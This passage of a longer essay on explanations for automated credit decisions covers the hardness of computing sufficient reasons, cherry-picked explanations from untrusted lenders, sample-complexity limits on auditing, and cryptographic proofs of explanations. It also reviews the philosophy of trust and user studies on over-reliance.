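| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | −1.96% | 13.0% | 90.4% |
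| Large photographs (ImageNet) | −4.7% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −0.89% | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | −0.32% | 39% | 95.9% |

Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual. Afterwards, producing a reason for a large photograph takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, while three methods that explain an already trained network took between two and four and a half minutes. Two of those three were more reliable on large photographs, with pass rates of 89 and 91 percent, but their reasons covered 20 and 79 percent of the image.

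These pass rates do not guarantee that a reason is correct, because an attack can miss a counterexample. Almost one in five of the reasons for large photographs failed. Training also cannot remove the computational hardness. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding a smallest reason for a ReLU network is NP-complete even if the other features can take only one fixed set of values. For a small network, though, a lender could have a solver verify each proposed reason with one check, whereas the deletion algorithm needs one check per feature. None of the tests used loan data, so it is unknown how much accuracy a lender would lose.

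### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for avoiding the problem altogether in a 2019 paper, which urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. Rudin reasons that an interpretable model is its own explanation, but a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some people, who will have no way of knowing it. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original model.

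This is a strong argument against simplified copies of a model and against scores that only approximate it. It does not apply to a sufficient reason that a solver has proved, or to a counterfactual that the lender has run through the model, because both are exactly true of one decision without describing the rest of the model.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. Rudin argues that on tables of data with meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones once someone has prepared the data carefully. A prominent example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. The argument is much weaker for photographs and free text, where the features are pixels or words. A lender also can't tell from one criminal justice example how much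 accuracy it would lose by using a simple model, but it can measure this by training both kinds of model on its own records.

Marques-Silva objects that even models with a reputation for being interpretable need explaining. In one of the survey's examples, a path through a small decision tree tests five features, although two of them settle the outcome. An applicant who reads such a path may conclude that all five facts mattered. The number of superfluous tests on a path can grow without limit as the number of features grows. The objection is correct, but the deletion algorithm can remove these tests from a tree's explanation with little computation, so the objection is a reason to explain trees properly and gives little reason to prefer a network.

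A commercial objection is harder to dismiss. If a lender publishes a readable model, competitors can copy it and applicants can game it. For example, an applicant who learns that having a guarantor earns two points may find one who could never pay. SCHUFA accepted some of this risk when it published its twelve criteria. A lender can instead keep its readable model private and send each applicant only the reason for her own decision, but then she has to trust the lender that the reason is true.

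## Checking an explanation when the provider is not trusted

Even when a lender correctly computes its reason for refusing a loan, the applicant must trust the lender that the reason is correct. The lender may be tempted to distort the reason, because the applicant could use it in a complaint. Whether she, or someone acting for her, can detect a false reason depends on its content and on how much access they have to the model.

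### What one run can settle

Anyone who can run the model can check a claimed counterfactual with a single run. A claimed sufficient reason, however, covers every application that shares the listed facts, and Barceló and colleagues proved that checking one is coNP-complete for neural networks. Unless NP equals coNP, which few theorists believe, some true claims of this kind have no short, quickly checkable proof that the lender could attach.

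A counterfactual is also harder to check when the lender claims it is the closest, because that is a claim about every smaller change. If the lender says that two changes are the fewest possible on a form with sixty yes/no questions, the checker can verify this with sixty runs of the model, one for each single change. If the lender says ten, the checker would have to try almost 18 billion smaller sets of changes. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) suggest sampling at random among the smaller changes and starting again from any that reverses the decision. Finding one proves that the lender's counterfactual was not the closest, but even many failed samples are only weak evidence that it was.

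### Explanations picked by an interested party

A lender can also mislead without stating anything false. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, where the giver and receiver of an explanation want different things. A lender that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest. The paper argues that the lender can usually find one, because it controls the explanation method and its settings, the exact shape of the model, and often the data the method uses for comparison.

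Their experiments show how much freedom this gives. They applied four scoring methods to a tree ensemble's income prediction for one person. The tree version of SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. On a German credit data set with twenty features, they found more than a hundred different counterfactuals for every person.

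Changing the model has a similar effect. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. For a typical person in the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree ensemble also worked for logistic regression. A bank with two equally accurate models can therefore pick the one whose explanations are more convenient. It can also keep the model and change the comparison group. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved almost all of the score from one feature to the other.

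Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial settings such explanations are "either trivial or harmful". This is convincing for scores, since nothing about the model determines which of two reasonable scoring methods is right. It is less convincing for counterfactuals, because all hundred may be true and each gives the applicant something she can test. The bank can still choose which true counterfactuals to omit, which matters most when an omitted one concerns race or nationality.

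### Auditing from decisions and explanations alone

An applicant usually cannot run the lender's model, but she could compare her explanation with those given to other applicants. A consumer organisation might collect thousands of decisions with their explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many decisions and explanations the organisation would need.

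They treat a local explanation as a pair: a region *Rₓ* around the applicant *x*, and a simple rule *gₓ* that is supposed to match the model *f* inside that region. For example, the lender might tell an applicant that it refuses people who earn between €28,000 and €34,000 and have lived at their address for less than two years. The region is a box in the space of applications, and the rule is simply "refuse". The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

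L(*x*) = Pr( *gₓ*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*z*) | *z* lies in *Rₓ* ),

where *z* is a random applicant. If the lender approves 3 percent of the people in the box, the local loss is 0.03.

The auditor chooses a threshold γ for the local loss, such as 0.05. The *explainability loss* is the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use this measure because an average would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The *locality* λ is the smallest share of applicants that any explanation's region contains. A lender could make every explanation perfectly accurate by shrinking each region to a single person, but the explanations would then give applicants no information beyond the decision.

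The auditor sees *n* randomly drawn applicants with their decisions and explanations, and must estimate the explainability loss from this sample. She cannot choose which applicants to ask about. Her estimate may be off by up to ε, and the threshold γ has a small relative margin, also set to ε here.

One way to do the audit is to split the cases into two halves and test the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this needs at most

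1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²)

cases. If the smallest region holds one applicant in a thousand, the auditor needs thousands of cases before she can expect even a few inside it.

Their lower bound shows that no cleverer method can avoid this dependence on λ. For any auditor there is a model and a set of explanations, each consisting of a box and a constant answer, for which her estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever

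*n* ≤ 1 / (2592 × λ^(1−8ε)).

The proof sets up two situations that the auditor must tell apart. With ε = 0.01, about 50 percent of the explanations are bad in one and about 54 percent in the other, so no single estimate is accurate for both. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg build the models so that a few cases from one region carry no information about which situation holds. With probability at least 5/6, each situation still has a probability of at least 2/5 given the data, so the auditor's estimate is inaccurate with probability at least 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/3. The theorem applies when λ is below ε² and the data include at least one continuously varying feature.

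How small λ gets depends on the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model accepts the outer and inner spheres but not the middle one. If an explainer uses round regions and linear rules, then at any point on the outer sphere either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the region holds at most a share 3^(1−*d*) of the cases. This is because the spheres curve too much for a linear rule to fit well in a larger region.

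Putting this share into the lower bound, with ε = 0.01, gives the following numbers.

| Features (*d*) | Share of cases in the region, λ = 3^(1−*d*) | Number of cases that is still too few |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 |
| 20 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 84,000 |
| 50 | 4.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The calculation is only illustrative, because it takes the share from a theorem about linear rules on round regions and the lower bound from a theorem about constant answers on boxes. The number of cases required may also be far higher than the table suggests. For twenty features and γ = 0.1, the upper bound is around 10¹⁵ cases. The two bounds grow with 1/λ in the same way, but the gap between them is huge.

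The theorem concerns a fine distinction, but an auditor might settle for catching a lender that invents all its explanations. This should take fewer cases, since a single applicant who falls into another's region can contradict the other's explanation. This point and the estimates below are inferences from the setup, not results in the paper. With twenty features and every region the size given in the table, 84,000 cases would produce about six such coincidences, barely enough to raise suspicion. With fifty features, even if all eight billion people alive applied, the chance of any coincidence would be less than one in 3,000.

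Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users without access to a model can never guarantee, even collectively, that it is trustworthy. But they accept that explanations from Anchors, which is designed to make its regions as large as possible, can be auditable on tabular data with few features. Short reasons also help because they apply to more applicants. If features behave like coin flips, a reason with three yes/no facts applies to one applicant in eight, while a reason with twenty applies to about one in a million. Explanations of the neural networks that Ignatiev and colleagues timed needed almost twenty facts on average.

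Even a successful audit of this kind would show only that the explanations match the decisions. The explanations could still mislead in other ways. The framework does not cover Shapley values, because a list of scores does not specify a region or a rule that others could test.

### Letting the auditor run the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is to give the auditor more access to the model. If she can choose her own inputs, she can generate applications inside even a tiny region instead of waiting for them to turn up. She can then estimate the local loss to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence from 738 random applications in the region, however small λ is. This follows from a standard bound that Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri apply to Anchors. However, she needs a way to generate realistic applications.

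But an auditor with this much access may gain little from the lender's explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that she should ignore them and test the decisions directly. The calculations in *XAudit* support this approach when the provider may be lying. Suppose changing only an applicant's nationality reverses the decision for one applicant in a hundred. An auditor who tests about 300 random applicants, each with both nationalities, has a 95 percent chance of finding such a case. Checking the stated accuracy of one Anchors explanation to within one percentage point, by contrast, takes about 18,400 runs.

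Explanations can save the auditor much work if the provider is truthful. *XAudit* studies how to find out whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature. For a linear model with continuous features, the auditor needs only one closest counterfactual, which is the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. It changes every feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. If the model is a decision tree and the provider reveals the path behind each decision, the auditor may in the worst case need about as many queries as the tree has nodes. In tests on trees of depth 15, she needed far fewer on average.

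| Data set and feature of interest | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors explanations similarly do not help an auditor of linear models at all in the worst case, but typical ones more than halved the number of queries on the income data. These averages make auditing look more practical than the worst-case bounds do, but every tree in the table used the feature in question, and the search stops at the first path that contains it. To confirm that a tree never uses the applicant's sex, the auditor would have to explore the whole tree.

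An auditor who has a model's weights can do more than query it. For small networks and tree ensembles, she can usually check a sufficient reason with a solver in seconds. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses similar verification tools to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's exact Shapley values, so an auditor could reject any reported score outside them. With the source code and training data, she could also detect tampering with the explanation program, but she could not determine from them which of several legitimate scoring methods the lender should have used.

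An auditor cannot tell from queries alone whether the lender is answering with the model it uses on customers. *XAudit* suggests that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor's queries. A lender that considers its model a trade secret may resist this, and the third party would still have to verify that it had received the model used on customers.

### A rival who tries to mislead

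Complexity theorists have long studied how a checker with limited computing power can learn the truth from more powerful parties it does not trust. In an *interactive proof*, the checker questions a prover and accepts only answers that a liar would be unlikely to produce. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to explanations in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. They present it as a response to complexity barriers that, in their view, make the GDPR's right to explanation unenforceable. That view goes too far, because the GDPR does not require the formal guarantees that are hard to compute, but the method is still useful.

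The method trains three programs together. Arthur, the classifier, receives only a few features of each case. Either Merlin or Morgana picks these features, Merlin to try to lead Arthur to the right answer and Morgana to try to lead it to a wrong one. Arthur is not told which program picked them and may reply "don't know".

Morgana prevents Merlin and Arthur from colluding through a code. Suppose Arthur has to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could show Arthur a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, but only because Merlin's choice of patch would signal the answer. Once Morgana can send a patch of sky from a boat picture, Arthur has to stop relying on the code, and Merlin has to send features that distinguish boats from islands.

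Two measurable error rates then limit how uninformative Merlin's features can be. Let *a* be the share of cases that Arthur gets wrong, or declines to answer, with Merlin's features, and *b* the share in which Morgana fools him, each taken for the class where it is higher. If both classes are equally common, a random case that contains a feature chosen by Merlin belongs to the class it indicated with an average probability of at least

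1 − *a* − *rb* / (1 − *a* + *rb*).

With both error rates at 5 percent and *r* = 1, this is 90 percent. With *r* = 6 it falls to 71 percent.

The factor *r* grows when Morgana searches less well than Merlin, and when uninformative features cluster in a way that protects a code. For instance, six photographs in one class might each show a different fish, while a single photograph in the other class shows all six. Each fish is equally common in both classes, yet Morgana can use them to fool Arthur on only one photograph. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot yet measure this clustering on complex data, and they assume it is small.

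One test of the method used census records and a deliberately sexist classifier that accepted only men. Merlin could show Arthur one feature per person and was penalized for showing sex. Without Morgana's influence, Merlin hid the discrimination by showing education for men and working hours for women. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 percent of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex. With a much larger penalty, Merlin hid the discrimination again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 percent, so it could no longer discriminate reliably.

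An employer could therefore supply Arthur and Merlin while an auditor supplies her own Morgana. If her Morgana rarely fools Arthur, the features Merlin shows must be informative about the decisions, and the auditor can check them for protected characteristics. Her Morgana has to be about as powerful as the employer's Merlin, which is feasible for short forms, since fourteen features have only 3,432 subsets of size seven.

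The experiment left out marital status and relationship, two features that correlate strongly with sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues included them, Merlin could use them to signal sex. The auditor would see those features but would still have to decide whether using them amounts to discrimination. The method also requires the employer to adopt a classifier trained in this way, so the auditor cannot use it to check a model already in use.

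### Proving the computation without showing the model

Cryptographic methods can check an existing model while keeping its weights secret. The lender first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the lender from later claiming to have committed to different ones. For each decision, the lender then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the applicant verify a statement about the committed model without revealing anything else. If all applicants check their proofs against the same commitment, the lender cannot use one model for decisions and another for explanations.

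*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for LIME, a popular explanation method. LIME draws random points near the applicant, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's largest weights serve as the explanation. A dishonest lender could cheat at any of these steps, so the proof has to cover each one.

- The lender could keep drawing points until the explanation looked harmless. It therefore commits to a secret number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and their sum determines the points.
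- The lender could misreport the model's outputs, so the proof covers every prediction.
- The lender could report the wrong linear model. Repeating the fit inside the proof would be slow, so the proof shows only that the reported fit is within a stated margin of the best possible one.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three data sets, two of them about credit, using 300 points per explanation. For neural networks, creating a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. A variant called BorderLIME first looks for a nearby point with the opposite decision, because the points around an applicant far from the cutoff may all get the same decision, which makes them useless for an explanation. Creating a proof for this variant took almost five minutes.

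These proofs establish that the lender ran LIME as promised on the committed model. They do not establish that LIME describes the model well or that the facts in the applicant's file are correct. A lender can train a biased model whose LIME explanations look innocent, and ruling that out would take a further proof about how the lender trained the model. The commitment fixes the method and settings, but the lender may be the one who chooses them.

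A proof of a counterfactual would avoid some of these problems. The lender would only need to prove that the committed model refuses the actual application and accepts the changed one, which takes two predictions instead of 300. The statement would be true however the lender had trained the model, but the lender could still choose which counterfactual to prove.

Claims about all inputs in a region are harder to prove, but *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, PANDA, that can prove some of them. PANDA can show that no change within a set range around one input alters a network's answer. It builds on the CROWN method, which encloses each unit's response between two straight lines and carries these limits through the network to the output. In the proof, comparing a line with an S-shaped response at only four points is enough to confirm that the line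 stays above it across a whole interval.

| What the proof shows | Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender computed LIME as promised | Two layers of 16 units | 1.2 min | 0.11 s | 10 KB | Yadav and colleagues |
| The same for BorderLIME | Two layers of 16 units | 4.9 min | 0.30 s | 18 KB | Yadav and colleagues |
| No change within the range alters the answer | 2.9 million weights, ReLU | 3.8 min | 9.6 s | 17 MB | Zhong and colleagues |
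| The same | 2.9 million weights, tanh (an S-shaped response) | 5.6 min | 14.3 s | 32 MB | Zhong and colleagues |

An earlier system for such claims could handle only about a hundred weights because its computation grew exponentially with the number of units, whereas PANDA's grows only polynomially. CROWN's limits can be too loose to prove a true claim, so this polynomial growth is consistent with the general problem being coNP-complete. For the same reason, the applicant cannot infer that a claim is false because the lender has no proof of it. Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified.

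The timings are for a version that omits the steps that hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect those steps to lengthen proving by a small constant factor. The proof is also about a copy of the network with rounded numbers, and the copy's agreement with the original has been checked only by tests. The proof covers only nearby values of the remaining features, whereas a sufficient reason must hold for any values they take. A lender could in principle widen the range, but CROWN's limits become looser as the range grows, so it would prove fewer true reasons.

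Both systems also assume that the mathematical problem underlying their elliptic-curve commitments is hard to solve. A lender that could solve it efficiently could pass off any model as the one it had committed to. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the problem, so a regulator that accepts such proofs would need a plan for replacing the cryptography.

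## Whether an explanation gives grounds for trust

Even a cryptographic proof that the lender computed an explanation as promised can't show a loan applicant that the model is any good, and she may have made up her mind about the lender long before she saw the proof. Complexity theory bears only on whether people have evidence that justifies trusting a system, and it takes experiments to find out whether they actually trust it.

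### Trusting and having reason to trust

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, treats trust as a person's attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Shen wants designers to match trust to trustworthiness rather than maximize trust. Shen's example of too much trust is Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed after the pilots kept relying on the autopilot despite a failed altimeter. By this standard, an explanation that makes people trust a bad model does harm.

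Philosophers usually mean more by trust than confidence. Kearns credits Annette Baier with the observation that we are disappointed when something we merely rely on fails, but can feel betrayed when someone we trust fails us. On that view, an applicant relies on the credit model and trusts, or distrusts, the lender. Shen similarly distinguishes trust in a tool from trust in whoever uses it. Shen's example is two nations that agree each other's nuclear weapons work but still fear how the other will use them. Likewise, an applicant can accept that a model predicts defaults well but doubt that the lender uses it fairly.

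Kearns adds that trust depends on the circumstances. He lent his car to a newly licensed friend, who then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Afterwards, Kearns still let the friend drive the car alone in the suburbs, but not in the city. A lender might similarly have good reason to trust its model on salaried applicants but little reason to trust it on self-employed applicants, if the data include few of them.

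### The argument from intractability

The hardness results suggest an argument against relying on explanations to create trust. The paper on Merlin-Arthur classifiers comes close to it when it describes complexity barriers as making the GDPR's right to explanation unenforceable. In full, the argument would run:

1. An explanation gives someone good reason to trust a model only if it is correct.
2. She can rely on its being correct only if someone guarantees that it is.
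3. For many models, nobody can deliver that guarantee efficiently unless P = NP.
4. So explanations cannot give anyone good reason to trust those models.

Premise 1 is nearly right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* objects that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a black box and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The premise still holds if "correct" includes approximations with an accurately stated margin of error. But correctness alone isn't enough for trust. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, quotes an older standard from research on expert systems, under which a justification shows why a system's actions are reasonable given the principles of the field where it is used. None of the guarantees in the earlier sections shows this. For example, an explanation could correctly state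 that an applicant's address guaranteed her refusal, and that would be a reason to trust the lender less.

Premise 2 is the weakest. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the best argument for it. When a second program explains an opaque medical algorithm by drawing a heat map or a decision tree, the doctor sees an appealing picture, but it is unclear why she should think it represents the algorithm, since the second program is opaque too. Using a third program to explain the second would raise the same doubt about the third.

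This regress stops once she can test the claim without relying on the program that produced it. She can confirm a counterfactual by running the original model once on the changed input. This test works whether the explainer found the change by careful search or by luck.

A good record can also stop the regress. Durán and Jongsma hold that a record of reliable results can justify believing an opaque algorithm, so they can hardly reject the same evidence for an opaque explainer. Suppose a lender's program produces sufficient reasons quickly but without proof. The lender picks 299 of them at random and has a solver check each one, which should take minutes for a small network. If more than 1 percent of the program's reasons were false, the chance of all 299 passing would be less than 5 percent. So if they all pass, the lender has good evidence that the next reason is correct, although nobody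 has proved it. The applicant has the same evidence only if she believes the lender's report of the test or an independent auditor with access to the model repeats it. Outsiders without access may need to check impossibly many cases.

Premise 3 is narrower than it seems, because most of the striking theorems concern the *smallest* reason or the *closest* counterfactual, and an explanation can be correct without being either. A reason that includes an unnecessary fact is still true. The relevant result is that checking whether a reason is sufficient is coNP-complete for neural networks and tree ensembles. Even so, a lender can confirm many claims, as the table shows.

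| What the lender claims | What confirming it takes | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A steady income would have got you the loan | One run of the model | No |
| At least 99 percent of applications with these facts get refused | 299 random runs without an exception, for 95 percent confidence | No |
| These facts guaranteed the refusal (linear model, tree or monotonic model) | A quick exact check | No |
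| The same (small network or tree ensemble) | A solver, usually for seconds | Rarely in practice |
| The same (large network) | No known efficient method | Yes |
| Nationality never changes a decision (large network) | No known efficient method, though one pair of runs can refute it | Yes |

The conclusion now holds only for claims about every possible application, and only when the model is too large for a solver and has no structure that makes such claims easier to check. A bank that uses a large language model to read applications is in that position. An applicant who would trust the model only if the bank could guarantee the model's reasons has no grounds for trusting it, though the bank can still give her a counterfactual that she can test.

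### Trusting a tested black box

The argument also leaves open whether people need explanations to have grounds for trust. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and Shen notes that patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop.

Durán and Jongsma defend this practice under the name *computational reliabilism*. A doctor is justified in believing a program's results if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adopt four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work by Durán and Formanek: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model's idealisations, the history of successes and failures with such systems, and expert judgement. London takes a similar position, arguing that doctors' own decisions are often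 harder to explain than critics of black boxes assume, and that verified accuracy can matter more than explaining how a result came about when medicine's causal knowledge is incomplete.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a reliable algorithm can stop being reliable. They imagine one that correctly diagnoses more severe cancer in patients from a postal area with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep sending people from that area for surgery they don't need. Nobody notices, because removing a tumour that would never have done harm looks like successful treatment. Doctors used aspirin for years before anyone understood how it worked, but aspirin's effects don't change from year to year. Véliz and colleagues also note that Durán and Jongsma call transparency "necessary,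 although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their own claim that reliabilism does not require transparency.

Lenders have a version of the surgeon's problem. A lender learns in time whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. It therefore has the least evidence about refusals, the decisions that applicants most want explained. It could gather that evidence, at some cost, by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

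Testing can justify trust in a black box, and it is often better evidence than an explanation. But the tests have to cover the decisions in question, and someone has to keep repeating them.

### What running or reading a model can settle

Shen makes the stronger claim that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas being able to run the model at will is both. Shen ranks people by their access to a model: those who don't know it exists, those who know but can barely use it, those who can run it freely, and those who can also see inside and understand it. To evaluate trust, a person expresses what they trust the model to do as a test of its behaviour, then runs the test.

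Shen's short proof shows that running the model is enough for trust defined that way. Shen concedes that this may take enormous effort in practice. For some questions it is hopeless. To confirm from runs alone that nationality never affects a lender's decisions, an auditor would have to try every possible application. But if the lender uses a table of points and nationality earns none, she can see the answer in seconds without running anything. Shen allows for such cases, where both the model and the question are simple.

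Shen is right that reading a complicated model is not enough to justify trusting it. Engineers trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one. Publishing a network's weights can therefore leave important questions unanswered, as the puzzle lender shows. One version of it applies its 250 conditions only to newcomers. With one extra hidden unit, it could also require newcomers to hold a particular nationality. Nationality would then change somebody's decision exactly when some newcomer can meet the other 250 conditions, and deciding whether any newcomer can is a 3-SAT problem. Even with every weight published, readers might be unable to tell whether the lender ever discriminates by nationality.

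Shen supports the point with theorems by Gödel, Church and Turing, which imply that nobody can answer some questions about some programs without running them. The obstacle here is computing time, not those theorems. A network with sixty yes/no features has a finite number of inputs, so trying them all would settle any question about its decisions, but doing so would take far too long.

Most applicants cannot run or read the model. OQ knew that SCHUFA had scored her, but she could not try other inputs. Both halves of Shen's thesis describe what an auditor might do on behalf of people like her.

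### Reasons that people are owed anyway

A good record shows that a model is usually right. If it is right about nine refusals in ten, a refused applicant should expect that it was probably right about her, but she can't tell from that figure whether her refusal was a mistake. An explanation might help her find out. If it cites a late payment when she paid on time, she has found the error, whatever she thinks of the model in general.

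The argument from intractability would therefore not apply to much of the law even if it were sound. The Court of Justice of the European Union tied the GDPR right to two purposes, checking data and contesting decisions, and neither depends on trust. Kenji, the job applicant in Huang and Grote's example, needs to learn that he would have been hired if he were white, even though learning this will presumably make him trust the employer less.

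Durán and Jongsma accept part of this. They argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. A lender that reliably knows an applicant's risk of default must also decide how much risk is too much, and answer for that decision.

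Véliz and colleagues disagree with Durán and Jongsma about whether doctors can answer for a model they don't understand. Véliz and colleagues think that opacity lets value judgements go unexamined. A program that recommends chemotherapy may include a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient could tell. They also suspect that clinicians who could retrace a recommendation would be easier to hold accountable. Durán and Jongsma respond that doctors already take responsibility for MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't give the patient any reasoning to dispute.

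### Whether seeing the model helps people catch its mistakes

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a system are expected to notice when they are relying on it too readily. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people do this, in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

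Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the apartments used to compare all the groups, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

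| Experiment | People | What was different | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting that price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

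People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although copying it would have improved their estimates. This was true even in the first experiment, where they reported more confidence in their model than people with the eight-feature black box reported in theirs.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. The third and fourth experiments fit that explanation and suggest that asking overseers for their own judgement first and flagging unusual cases would be easy remedies. The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task, so a trained loan officer might do better.

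Later evidence is no more encouraging. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people given no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, the gain was 0.09, and in the studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.05 and not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means the typical person with explanations outperforms about 54 percent of the people without them. Counterfactuals, which Haag took to include Anchors, had an estimated effect of −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

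Accuracy can hide a change in *over-reliance*, which means following wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Written explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 when it broke its advice down. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

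*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) comes closest to the conditions in a lender's office. It reanalyses two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with AI advice. Some saw a score for each feature, and others saw rules or summaries that the paper calls "model-centric", although the rules in the loan task came from Anchors, which explains single decisions. When the AI was right, feature scores raised the odds of a correct decision by 46 percent, while high stated confidence nearly tripled them.

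When the AI was wrong and unsure, the effect of feature scores depended on the person. The scores cut the copying of wrong advice from about 28 percent to 11 percent among people who said they don't much enjoy hard thinking, but raised it from 17 percent to about 24 percent among those who do. This finding rests on only 133 decisions. The coefficients for the hiring task imply the same reversal between the two groups, but with far higher rates of copying, roughly 60 to 80 percent. These results are weak evidence that the same explanation can help some loan officers and mislead others.

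### Whether trust follows correct explanations

People report somewhat more trust in systems that explain themselves. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4 percent of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and the correlation does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

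To find that out, a study has to vary the correctness of the explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an experiment that did this with 327 participants, 286 of whom gave usable answers. Each person labelled fifteen tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's verdicts on screen. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time. Some people saw highlights on four words that drove the verdict, some saw highlights on randomly chosen words, and some saw no highlights. The table gives their average trust on a five-point scale.

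| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Trust varied with the classifier's accuracy much more than with the explanation's. Random highlights lowered trust compared with faithful ones only for the classifier of middling accuracy, and explanations never raised trust above its level without them.

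The results for behaviour were different. When people had answered correctly and the best classifier was wrong, they switched to its answer 36 percent of the time with faithful highlights, 17 percent with random highlights and 6 percent with none. These figures are uncertain, because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one such opportunity to switch. Still, they suggest that a faithful explanation may make a wrong decision more persuasive, a danger that remains even when the explanation is guaranteed to be correct.

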